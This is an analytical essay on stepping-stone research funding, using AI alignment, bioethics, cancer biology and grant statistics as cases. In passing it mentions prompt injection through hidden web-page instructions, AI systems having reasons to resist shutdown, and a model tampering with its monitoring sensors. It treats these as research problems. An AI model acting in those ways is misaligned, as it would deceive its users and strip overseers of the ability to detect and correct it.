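# Does funding tractable near-term problems build capacity for harder long-term ones?

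## What the strategy claims and how to test it

Research funders sometimes care most about a problem that hardly anyone knows how to attack. They can fund work on that problem now, knowing that years may pass with little to show. Or they can fund an easier, related problem and expect the field that grows around it to move on to the hard one.

Stepping-stone funding means paying for work on an easier problem partly to build capacity for a harder one. The campaign against hookworm in the American South is an old example from public health, and funders of AI safety research now face the same choice. The easier problem has to be tractable, meaning that competent people can make visible progress on it within a normal grant period of about one to five years. Capacity means the trained people, methods, data, institutions and standing that a field can draw on.

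The strategy claims first that money spent on a tractable problem builds capacity, and second that people will go on to use that capacity for the harder problem. The first claim is fairly easy to believe and to check. The second is about carry-over, the use of that capacity on the harder problem, which has to be judged separately for each part of the capacity. Talent carries over when people who trained on the easier problem go to work on the harder one. Methods carry over when the tools, data and techniques also work on the harder problem. Institutions carry over when the laboratories, journals and grant panels support work on it. The agenda carries over when the field still treats solving the harder problem as its purpose.

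Suppose a foundation wants a way to predict large earthquakes days in advance. Nobody has a promising method, so the foundation spends five years paying for early-warning systems, which detect a quake that has already begun and send an alert seconds before the shaking reaches a city. The programme trains thirty seismologists, and six of them later join a small prediction group at another university that could not run without them. The programme has therefore supplied talent for the harder problem. But the institute that the foundation built measures its success by seconds of warning and stops mentioning prediction in its calls for proposals, and young researchers who want permanent jobs there work on faster alerts, so the institute no longer pursues the original goal. Board members could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the programme succeeded, depending on whether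 they judge it by its alumni or by its calls for proposals.

That institute underwent agenda drift, a field's gradual move from the harder goal to goals that are easier to fund, measure or finish. This can happen without anyone deciding it should. The easier work may still be valuable (early warnings save lives), which is one reason people inside a drifting field seldom notice a loss.

### Near-term and long-term work on AI alignment

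Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, then test it to find out what it has learned. The tests cover only some of the situations in which the model will be used.

Near-term robustness work concerns the failures of systems already in use. One branch, adversarial robustness, is about whether a model keeps giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately alters the inputs to cause errors. An attacker may change a few pixels so that a model mislabels a photograph. An attacker may also use prompt injection, such as hiding instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*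 (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes defences against prompt injection among its priorities, along with safeguards that survive when somebody retrains an openly released model. These problems can be stubborn, but they are tractable in the sense that a researcher can build an attack, count how often it works, change the defence and count again.

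That loop fails when people cannot check the work. The Alignment Project, an international research fund, gives the example of a model writing code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight is the problem of how to reward the right behaviour in such cases. Proposed methods try to break a judgement that people cannot make into smaller ones that they can. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) attributes the difficulty to missing ground truth. Researchers can fix a fault and try again when a person can see it in a transcript, but if the model is smarter than its overseers, the fault may be too subtle for them to find. Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, thought in late 2025 that the field had not yet really faced this problem, because people could still review what models did.

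One popular plan is to hand the hard part to AI systems that do alignment research, but this plan faces the same difficulty. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure would concentrate these systems' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Other long-term work is theoretical. Almost any goal gives a system that pursues it a reason to resist shutdown or modification, since the system can't achieve anything when it is off. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists this among the core problems on one view of the field, which it calls "orthodox". A theory of goal-directed agents would explain when such reasons arise and whether anybody could design a capable system without them. It is hard to predict what a year's progress on that theory would look like, so a grant panel has little basis for judging the work.

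Researchers dispute where near-term work ends and long-term work begins. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that people in the wider field of AI ethics and policy used the two terms to cover four different things: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects on society are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A topic can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another. If present-day algorithms entrench inequality for generations, for example, the capability is near-term and the impact is long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that a two-way split leads researchers to neglect such topics.

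Within AI alignment, some people doubt that a separate, harder problem exists. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer plex, argues that making today's AI products behave and making a superintelligence safe are different problems, and that solving one does not solve the other. A commenter on the essay asked what evidence there was that current methods would fail to transfer to more capable models. *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), a news article in Transformer, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso thinks current strategies will be enough. If that is right, there is no harder problem for near-term work to build capacity for. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were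 still working "on easy mode", since models were not yet really superhuman. Leike's point seems stronger, because success on outputs that people can check is only weak evidence about outputs that they cannot, though it is not evidence of failure either.

The border between near-term and long-term problems also shifts. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so human staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Research on how to verify this oversight is now on the same list of priorities as prompt injection.

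A patron can practically separate tractable problems from harder ones by asking whether anybody could tell, within the life of a grant, that the work had succeeded. This is close to plex's explanation of where the money goes. An experiment on a current model reliably yields something publishable, while in superintelligence theory it is hard to judge who will make progress or even what would count as progress. plex guesses that only tens of people in the world work on the main open questions, though that number depends on which questions plex counts as the main ones.

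Parts of the hard problem may already be tractable. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) planned in its 2025 research agenda to split the problem into well-defined pieces and pay specialists from other fields, such as complexity theorists, to solve them. It thought that existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists. The team also described how drift can start. Researchers struggle to identify the most critical problems, so they concentrate on those that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable and neglect others.

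### Four questions to ask of any case

Nearly every successful field solved easy problems before hard ones, so a field's history is evidence for stepping-stone funding only if it shows more than that sequence.

1. **Did the patron hold the harder goal at the time?** If it did not, a later benefit is a spillover, a useful result in an area other than the one the grant was meant for. Spillovers are welcome, but they do not show that a patron can plan for them.
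2. **Did the patron choose the easier problem partly to build capacity?** Letters, board minutes and grant announcements from the time count for more here than memoirs, because people who look back on a success tend to remember a plan.
3. **What moved on?** Talent, methods, institutions and agenda each need their own answer, as in the earthquake case.
4. **What would have happened otherwise?** There are two comparisons to make. One is with no funding at all, since some people would have reached the hard problem anyway. The other is with the same money spent directly on the hard problem, and this is the comparison that a patron needs most and that historians can hardly ever supply.

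A case that fails some of these tests can still be informative. For example, if methods carried over in a field where no funder had planned it, carry-over is possible, though funders may not be able to produce it deliberately.

### Muehlhauser's case studies of young fields

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety now named Coefficient Giving, has looked for lessons in the history of other fields. For its report *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) gathered candidate fields from collections of philanthropic case studies, from colleagues and from his own knowledge. He chose among them mostly on whether a field resembled research on risks from advanced AI as the foundation saw it in mid-2016, when that research was only beginning, and on whether usable histories of the field existed. The published report covers eight cases: bioethics, geriatrics, cryonics, molecular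 nanotechnology, neoliberal economics, the conservative legal movement in the United States, and the campaigns to protect the environment and to protect animals.

Bioethics received the most thorough examination. Doctors had long been presumed the authorities on medical ethics. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that the profession mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, and foundations and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, paid for research centres, workshops and visiting scholars. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready. Muehlhauser estimates that some $10–20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major part in remaking medical ethics. He thinks the funders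 did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" with the size of the effect.

That is also his main general finding. Most of the obvious ways to build a young field (workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres) have been tried before, and they often work. His typical case is the John A. Hartford Foundation, which by 2012 had made 560 grants worth $451 million to build up geriatric medicine in the United States. Many of the grants worked well and some disappointed, but the field would surely have grown much more slowly without them.

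He also finds that fields differ enormously in who pays, how actively the patrons steer, and how much of the growth comes from outside events. Neoliberal economics grew through decades of patient investment in academics and intellectuals, but its policies also favoured big business and the rich, who could pay for its spread, so a field without rich beneficiaries may not be able to copy it. Environmentalism grew mostly through small donations and luck. One of its strongest legal tools came from a 1969 law that requires American federal agencies to assess the environmental impact of major projects. The big environmental organisations had almost no part in creating the law and realised only later that they could sue under it. By the test above, the law was a windfall, so it isn't evidence for anyone's strategy.

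This evidence supports the claim that money can build capacity. It is much weaker evidence that capacity carries over from easier problems to harder ones, because in the clearest successes the patron paid directly for the field it wanted. The Hartford Foundation, for example, wanted to build geriatrics and funded it without starting on an easier problem.

Muehlhauser calls his impressions of the seven cases other than bioethics "even more likely to be mistaken". He wanted to spend under ten hours on the conservative legal movement and relied heavily on one book. Even for bioethics, he found the counterfactual hard to know. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew very slowly, and he suggests that their advocates may have hurt themselves by courting the public before they had much technical work to show and by disparaging scientists in neighbouring fields. But he adds that the doubtful feasibility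 of the core ideas might entirely explain the slow growth.

### The missing failures

Muehlhauser drew some of his candidates from a casebook of 100 of the "highest-achieving foundation initiatives" since 1900. Karnofsky (2012), in *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, had already reviewed it and found its usefulness "severely limited" by the lack of failure stories. The casebook did not record how many failures there were for each success. It also seemed to give some foundations generous credit, as when it implied that the Rockefeller Foundation's studies of population had slowed population growth. Karnofsky mostly blamed foundations, which publish very little of substance about whether their work had any effect.

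The same problem misleads people who study companies, as Denrell (2003) showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. A large share of firms disappear, so people can observe only the survivors, and books and the business press favour the successful ones among them. People who learn from this sample form false beliefs about what makes a firm succeed.

Patrons can make the same mistake. Suppose a hundred of them try stepping-stone funding, ten reach the harder goal, and historians write about only those ten. A reader of those histories finds that an easier problem came first every time and concludes that easier problems lead to harder ones, even though ninety of the patrons never reached the harder goal. Muehlhauser's second criterion, the availability of good sources, adds to this bias because historians rarely write about a field that died out after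 six years.

A field that drifts from its original goal usually survives, often under its old name, as nanotechnology did after its funders turned to more feasible chemistry and materials science. A test that measures success by whether a field survives will therefore count fields that drifted as successes.

Snodin and Kinniment (2021) tried to be more systematic. They studied ten academic fields that aim at a technology, including fusion power, RNA vaccines and quantum computing, and recorded which of 29 factors, such as early prototypes or funding that tolerates failure, were present each year. They also judged whether and when each field became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group. Eight of the ten did. The other two, atomically precise manufacturing and a programme to reverse ageing, lacked prototypes and met resistance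 from mainstream scientists. Two failures are only weak evidence for starting with something buildable, and Snodin and Kinniment say they had trouble finding fields that made some progress and then stalled. They suspect they knew of these two through the futurist and effective altruist circles they moved in, where unusually ambitious technologies get attention.

The definition also covers only money and people, so a field can sustain itself for decades without delivering its technology. The eight fields that became self-sufficient took a median of 18 years from the first deliberate work, with a range of 5 to 63. The end of a five-year grant is usually too early for a patron to judge whether a new field has moved on to the harder problem.

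## Arguments for and against starting with easier problems

Few funders can wait 18 years to learn whether a new field will reach its harder goal, and the histories they can read are mostly of successes, so they have to rely partly on argument. There are several reasons to expect work on an easier problem to lead to a harder one, and several to expect that it won't. Each depends on a premise that may hold in some fields but not others, so it helps to consider them separately.

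### How an easier problem could help

*How to Solve It* (Polya, 1945), a guide to solving mathematical problems, advises readers who are stuck to look for a "more accessible related problem" and solve that first. Suppose someone wants the length of the longest diagonal of a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, and knows only Pythagoras's theorem for right-angled triangles. An easier problem is to find the diagonal of the box's floor, which is √(*a*² + *b*²). That diagonal and the upright edge *c* are the short sides of another right-angled triangle, whose long side is the diagonal of the box. Using the theorem again gives √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²). The solver has reused both the result and the method of the easier problem, and Polya suggests checking whether each can be reused.

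The trick works because the two problems share structure, and here the solver can see the connection before starting, whereas researchers usually have to guess at it. Polya's advice is also meant for someone who has already tried the hard problem and intends to return to it. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, stresses the difference between working on problem A as a step towards problem C, which might block the whole project, and working on A because C looks hard. Two researchers could write the same papers for these different reasons, but a funder can ask each of them what they would do about C if they had the answer to A. Someone who took up A for the sake of C should have at least a rough answer.

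Quick feedback could help even if the easier and harder problems have no structure in common, because it trains judgement. A researcher who tests ten ideas a year and sees nine of them fail gets better at guessing which ones will fail. Someone who spends the same year on an idea that nobody can test may learn little and never find out that the idea was wrong. This argument assumes that the judgement still works on the harder problem. Weather forecasters learn the next morning whether it rained, and over the years they become good at saying how sure they are. A forecaster who turned to predicting wars thirty years ahead would keep some useful habits, such as writing down a probability, but would lose the daily correction that made their judgement good. This is a particular worry for alignment, where the hard problem is hard largely because people can't check the answers.

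Visible results also bring in people and money. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, used interviews and observation in university and company laboratories to trace how one approach to cancer spread through the United States. The approach combined the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes, with recombinant DNA methods for isolating, copying and moving genes, which researchers could use to test the theory. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since the agency had no such category before 1983. But established scientists did change their research to join in, and Fujimura concludes that by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many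 others had.

Growth like this helps a funder with a harder goal only if some of the newcomers will work on that goal, or if the respect they earn extends to colleagues who do. Presenting easy results as progress on the hard problem can also damage the hard problem's reputation. In the early 1980s AI researchers won large government programmes and considerable commercial interest, partly through expert systems, which applied rules written down by human specialists. These systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that they never wrote down, and the enthusiasm collapsed. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls finishing a PhD in 1990 and hearing that it was better to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

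Of the kinds of capacity that easier problems can build, tools and data depend least on anyone's intentions. Molecular biologists had worked mostly on bacteria, viruses and other simple organisms, and until the mid-1970s, as Fujimura explains, researchers had no means of testing theories of cancer at the molecular level. Then biologists learned to insert an animal gene into bacteria and grow the bacteria to get more copies of it. The bacteria they had been studying became a tool for studying human disease, so a method carried over to a much harder problem whether or not any funder had meant it to.

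Fujimura notes, however, that at first only specialists in the methods could use them efficiently, and that other laboratories took them up after people had standardised them. A funder who hopes that tools will outlast a problem may also need to pay for the duller work of standardising them. The harder problem must also need those tools, which is difficult to know in advance.

### Why success may not lead on

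The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that early AI researchers were counting any improvement in their programs, however trivial, as progress towards human-level intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy, borrowing the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards a moon landing. The monkey has made progress in the sense that it is a few metres closer to the moon, but it will never get there by climbing.

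In the 1960s, Dreyfus described a recurring pattern in AI of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" (quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, 2018). He saw signs of stagnation in machine translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving, all of which had started well.

However, people can know about the fallacy and still not know which first steps are false. Mitchell's examples include claims about the chess computer Deep Blue and a description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step towards general intelligence. Developers have since built far more capable and general systems by extending the approach behind GPT-3, so that step looks real. The objection is persuasive only when the objector can name an obstacle that the easier work doesn't address, as Dreyfus did for AI when he pointed to common sense.

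In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, Soares (2022) gives a reason why progress on easier alignment problems might not carry over to harder ones. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will rapidly extend to many new areas, but that whatever had kept its aims acceptable will not extend with them. He calls this the "sharp left turn". To show how it would affect the field's tools, he imagines somebody scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The observer decodes the visual cortex and makes steady progress up to the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools that worked for decoding images are of little help in decoding thoughts about topology.

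Soares supports work on interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal activity. But he thought that progress up to 2022 was "consistent with never hitting the more ambitious targets". He also imagines a critic who finds him too confident about the sharp left turn and thinks a little cleverness in training might be enough. Much of the dispute over near-term alignment work depends on whether an obstacle like the sharp left turn exists. If it doesn't, steady progress on today's models may continue.

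A project's name can make such an obstacle harder to notice. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained, in a passage Mitchell quotes, that researchers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" misled themselves about what it did. He told them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell makes the same complaint about benchmarks named after broad skills such as reading comprehension. Programs outscored people on these benchmarks partly by learning shortcuts. A funder could try McDermott's test on a grant proposal by striking out the word "alignment" and seeing whether the link to the harder problem is still apparent.

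Even a well-chosen easier problem can fail as a stepping stone because of how organisations behave. One cause of agenda drift is what sociologists call goal displacement, in which people come to treat the means to an end as the end itself. Robert Merton described it in 1940 among officials who kept to the rules even when doing so defeated their purpose. The imagined earthquake institute did the same when it began to judge itself by seconds of warning, and the change would become harder to reverse once the people hired to work on faster alerts were running the institute.

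Organisations that start with an easier problem can move on to a harder one. The American charity now called March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. After Jonas Salk's vaccine succeeded in 1955, the charity turned its volunteers and fundraising to birth defects, a broader and in many ways harder problem. But it had more or less finished its first task and needed another. Researchers in adversarial robustness may never have that reason to move on, because attackers can keep inventing new attacks and there is always another defence to test.

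Individual scientists face a related pressure to pick work they can finish. Fujimura calls a problem "doable" if a scientist can answer it and can also bring together the necessary money, laboratory space, staff, skills, materials and audience for the results within a fairly short time. A tumour virologist told her that funders wanted results "within a political time span" and would refuse anyone who warned them not to expect progress in five years. Oncogene research spread fast because its ready-made combination of theory and tools gave many laboratories doable problems at once.

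Choices like these also change what is doable later. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York moved from immunology to molecular biology under a new president, who replaced the old leadership with molecular biologists. A young scientist there would then presumably have found it easier to pursue a question about genes than one about the immune system, regardless of which was the better route to a cure. Fujimura was explaining how researchers came to agree on an approach, not whether they were right. Her account also gives patrons some hope, because if people partly make a problem doable, a patron can pay for whatever the hard problem lacks, such as ten-year salaries or a journal that will publish slow work.

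In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described most research as puzzle-solving. In his account, the members of a mature field share a theory and a stock of model solutions, together called a paradigm, and they choose problems that the paradigm gives them reason to think are solvable. Kuhn warned that really pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer, are often not puzzles, since they may have no solution.

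Kuhn did not see this narrowness as a defect, because detailed work on puzzles turns up results that the shared theory cannot explain. When enough of these accumulate, a field may replace the theory and, with it, its view of which problems are solvable. In Kuhn's account, then, small puzzles can lead to deep questions, but a funder can't choose which questions or how long it takes to reach them. The account also assumes that the field already has a paradigm.

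### Wentworth's selection model

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had hoped that his field would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster, but in December 2024 he called that hope "basically dead". *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) begins with a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth thinks that most AI safety researchers show this "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where searching is easy. He doesn't argue for this claim, and refers readers who disagree to a post by Soares and some of his own. Instead, he offers a new explanation of how a field might get into that state.

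In Wentworth's example, Alice and Bob are computer science graduates who have each just joined a training programme or won a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its overseers can't tell whether it is being truthful. After a few months she understands much better why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical work on AI governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer more easily. In the same time he gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders renew his grant. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters for alignment, but that is much harder to measure than whether he has results.

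Differences in retention can shift a field heavily toward easier problems, even if nobody changes their mind about which problems matter more. Suppose 50 researchers start on an easy problem and 50 on a hard one, and each year 90% of the first group stay with their problem but only 50% of the second do. After three years, about 36 (50 × 0.9³) are still on the easy problem and about 6 (50 × 0.5³) on the hard one, so six in seven of those remaining work on the easy problem. Recruiting equally for both wouldn't restore the balance. If 50 more people joined each side every year, the numbers would eventually level off at 500 and 100.

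This leaves out where people go when they leave, which is the main thing that a stepping-stone funder wants to know. Suppose everyone who leaves the easy problem moves to the hard one, and the other rates stay as they were. The hard problem then has about 14 researchers after three years instead of 6. If the leavers take jobs in industry instead, it still has 6. (How many have to move before the strategy pays for itself also depends on what each kind of researcher costs.)

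The arithmetic also leaves out how valuable either problem is, so it would produce the same 36 and 6 if the easy problem were the one that mattered. Wentworth concedes that on his model it is "totally possible that the easy things are the right things to focus on". However, a funder who sees most of a field working on a problem can't take this as much evidence that the problem is important, because selection would draw researchers to an easy problem either way.

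Wentworth extends the model to AI companies by imagining a chief executive who wants to build highly capable AI before anyone else and also needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker tells the executive that alignment is very difficult and that racing is incompatible with it. Another thinker's views could, if read loosely, allow for a race. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views that is even friendlier to racing than the original, so the patron selects among theories for reasons unrelated to the evidence for them.

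### The flinching model

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because newcomers seem to him to drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. His third character, Carol, is also looking into eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. In an extreme case nobody would see that anything was wrong, so nobody could correct the fault or train against it. She briefly wonders whether a solution could do without accurate sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the core of the problem. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier.

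Wentworth thinks Carol finds reasons for working on an easier problem after she has chosen it. She might add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. She might say that the easier version will be useful at the margin, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which may then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she does not consider the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He expects that if someone argued her out of one reason, she would soon give another.

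He may be right that Carol is arguing out of discomfort, but her argument could still be sound. Polya recommends simplifying a problem when stuck, and the test is whether Carol later removes the simplifying assumption.

The evidence for flinching is also thinner than the evidence for selection. Selection requires only that funders and researchers respond to visible results, as Fujimura's virologist described. To establish flinching, we would need to know what other people are thinking, and Wentworth apologises in advance to the researchers whose thoughts he is guessing at. If selection is the main cause, funders should be able to help by giving longer grants to people like Alice. But if Carol would flinch anyway, longer grants will mostly fund easier work, which is why Wentworth proposes recruiting people with a much stronger technical background.

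### Replies to Wentworth

When LessWrong readers later reviewed the post, one marked it down as unhelpful on balance, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. To illustrate, suppose solving the hard problem is worth 100 and a grant has a 1% chance of achieving it. The grant's expected value is 1. If solving the easy problem is worth 20 and a grant has a 30% chance of achieving it, that grant's expected value is 6.

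The sum assumes that a solution to the easy problem keeps its value if the hard one remains unsolved. Wentworth sees the hard problems as bottlenecks, so failing to solve them would undo the gains made elsewhere. In that case, solving an easy problem has value only if somebody also solves the hard one. The two sides seem to differ mainly on this point, and neither the selection model nor the flinching model bears on it.

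Even a bottleneck may be a poor choice of problem if nobody knows how to approach it. A commenter on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* cited the mathematician Richard Hamming, who held that a problem is important only if somebody has a reasonable attack on it. In a 1986 talk, Hamming gave the examples of time travel, teleportation and antigravity, which he and his colleagues sensibly didn't work on, even though solving them would have enormous consequences. By this standard Alice was right to leave. Wentworth himself says she had no traction, so her departure was a loss only if more time would have given her some. But if every researcher waits for a reasonable attack before starting, nobody will look for one, so a field probably needs a few people to work on problems that don't yet have one.

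The reviewer who defended tractability also endorsed a point by Leo Gao, an AI researcher. Gao observed that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, though a few people still do good work. He thought it was asking a lot to expect better from alignment. This is a fair answer to anyone who concludes from the number of weak papers that a field has failed, but it is less of an answer to the selection model, which concerns the work that attracts money and imitators. The few good people may do well in a field full of poor work, as long as its funders do not mistake them for failures.

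Another reviewer doubted the post's view of what alignment research is for. The reviewer thought that people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great work without directly trying to solve the big problem, and that defining the field by one problem is somewhat counterproductive when it could aim at deep scientific understanding. A funder who agreed would worry less about which problem a researcher had chosen and more about the researcher's taste, which is also hard for a grant panel to judge.

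### What each side should expect to see

Both sides expect a programme that starts with easier problems to produce papers, better scores and student applicants in its early years, whether or not the work later helps with harder problems. These early results therefore don't help decide which side is right.

The two views imply different patterns of movement between problems. If easier problems are good training, a noticeable share of researchers who start on them should take up harder ones within several years, and more should do so once they have secure jobs. If the streetlight view is right, most researchers who switch should, like Alice, move away from the hard problem. Some reluctance to switch would be unsurprising under either view, because changing topic has measurable disadvantages for scientists.

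The two sides also disagree about tools. If the problems share structure, people working on the harder one should be using methods and data from the easier one, and these should keep working as AI systems become more capable. Dreyfus and Soares would instead expect steady improvement followed by a fairly sudden failure at a particular obstacle. A long run of improvement fits both views, so this prediction may be hard to test until it is too late to be useful.

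A field's measures of success give an earlier sign of goal displacement. Researchers who still hold the original goal should replace each benchmark they beat with a harder one and be able to explain how the new one is closer to that goal. If goal displacement has set in, researchers will produce more benchmarks of about the same difficulty, and the original goal will gradually disappear from job advertisements and calls for proposals.

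A patron could test the two halves of Wentworth's explanation against each other by giving some researchers ten years of salary with no duty to publish. If selection explains why so few people work on the hard problem, many of these researchers should still be working on it several years later. If flinching explains it, most will have moved to something easier within months, even though their funding is secure.

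## Statistical studies of grants and changes of research topic

Without such an experiment, a funder can look at what usually happens when scientists change topic and at where the results of ordinary grants are used. Economists have studied both, using records of millions of papers and thousands of grants, and much of the best evidence comes from medicine. Scientists seldom move far from their earlier work, and when they do, the new work tends to have less impact. The results of grants often prove useful in areas the funder did not have in mind.

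### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measure how far a researcher has moved by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author cited before. They write each set of citations as a list of numbers, one number per journal, and calculate:

pivot = 1 − (*n* · *p*) / (|*n*| × |*p*|)

Here *n* is the list for the new paper and *p* is the list for the author's past work. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 if the lists have no journal in common.

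Suppose there are only two journals, one for virology and one for immunology. An author's 20 past citations all went to the virology journal, which gives the list (20, 0). The new paper cites the virology journal three times and the immunology journal four times, which gives (3, 4). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 20 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 60. The lengths of the lists are 20 and √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine similarity is 60 / (20 × 5) = 0.6 and the pivot is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If all seven new citations had gone to virology, the pivot would have been 0, and if they had all gone to immunology, it would have been 1. The pivot depends on the share of citations going to each journal, not on the total number.

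The pivot penalty is the fall in a work's measured impact as its author moves further from their earlier research. Hill and colleagues calculated the size of this move, or pivot, for 25.8 million papers and called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest.

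Hill and colleagues found that larger pivots did worse even among papers by the same researcher, so the penalty can't be due only to weaker researchers changing topics more. It also appeared among papers in the same journal, so it can't be due only to newcomers to a topic publishing in journals with fewer readers.

It is harder to rule out that researchers change topics when they have run out of good ideas, in which case they might have done just as badly by staying. The COVID-19 pandemic helps test this because it drew researchers from many fields to one topic for a reason unrelated to how their earlier work was going. Papers about the virus attracted unusual attention, but those by researchers whose earlier work was further from the topic still had less impact. An urgent problem that gets plenty of attention can apparently bring in researchers without making them as effective as those who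 already worked on related topics.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had one evaluator examine the study under an earlier title. According to Kao and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025), the evaluator praised the study's data and breadth but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the pattern, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance.

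The timing of rewards matters most for stepping-stone funding. Writing a first paper on a new topic is partly a way of learning it. A funder who wants to build capacity would accept a weak first paper if the fifth were good, so it may be wrong to measure the impact of each paper separately. Using the choice of journals to measure changes of topic is a particular problem for AI, because very different kinds of machine learning research appear at the same few conferences. A researcher could move from defending image classifiers to developing a theory of goal-directed agents and, by this measure, seem to have changed topic very little.

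A new problem also has no established specialists. If everyone who could work on it has to come from elsewhere, the patron doesn't have the choice implied by comparing 7.4% with 2.2%. The patron can still choose among those people, and the study gives some reason to prefer the ones whose past work is closer to the problem.

### When in a career people move

Studies that measure specialisation in other ways mostly also find that it helps. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) compared different periods in the careers of the same biomedical researchers. When a researcher's specialisation was one standard deviation higher, each paper received about 26% more citations. The benefit was smaller for experienced researchers, but specialisation was not a disadvantage at any career stage in the data.

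*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) found that the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than scientists in general during the first 12 years of their careers, and more after that. The study suggests that early switching may be a sign that someone found a topic uninteresting or too difficult to make progress on, as Alice did in Wentworth's example. Productive older scientists may switch because their secure jobs and reputations make it less risky. These correlations do not establish that switching late makes anyone more productive, but they fit the idea that a funder would do better to invite established researchers to work on a harder problem than to expect people to move to one just after their training.

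*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applications to doctoral programmes and found that people trying to change discipline faced a penalty at admission. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce work of exceptional impact. This counts against the view that pivots are difficult only because established scientists lose the expertise, contacts and reputation they have built up, since very young researchers have little of these to lose. It seems that people also need training that researchers in the new field take for granted.

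In the same study, the admissions penalty was roughly three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from somebody who published in the target discipline. This evidence is only suggestive, because applicants who can get such a letter may differ in other ways. If the recommendation causes the difference, a funder could make moving easier fairly cheaply by paying people who work on the harder problem to supervise students from the easier one.

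### What it costs to redirect a scientist

Patrons can also pay scientists to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money this takes. In the NIH's open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything within its broad mission of improving health. The agency also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for stated objectives, such as developing new technology for studying microbes in the human body. NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. The calls are therefore a fairly good model of a patron trying to get people to work on something they would otherwise neglect.

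To study the decision to apply, Myers paired about 140,000 potential applicants with individual targeted calls, forming some 20 million pairs. For each pair, an algorithm scored how closely the scientist's publications resembled the call, giving most weight to rare terms that appeared often in both. Myers then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying varied with this similarity and with the money on offer.

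The calculation has to account for competition. A large call for proposals attracts many applicants, and a scientist who expects this may not apply, so money will seem to have less effect than it does. Myers therefore predicted how many rivals each scientist would expect, based on how close other scientists' work was to the call, and controlled for that number.

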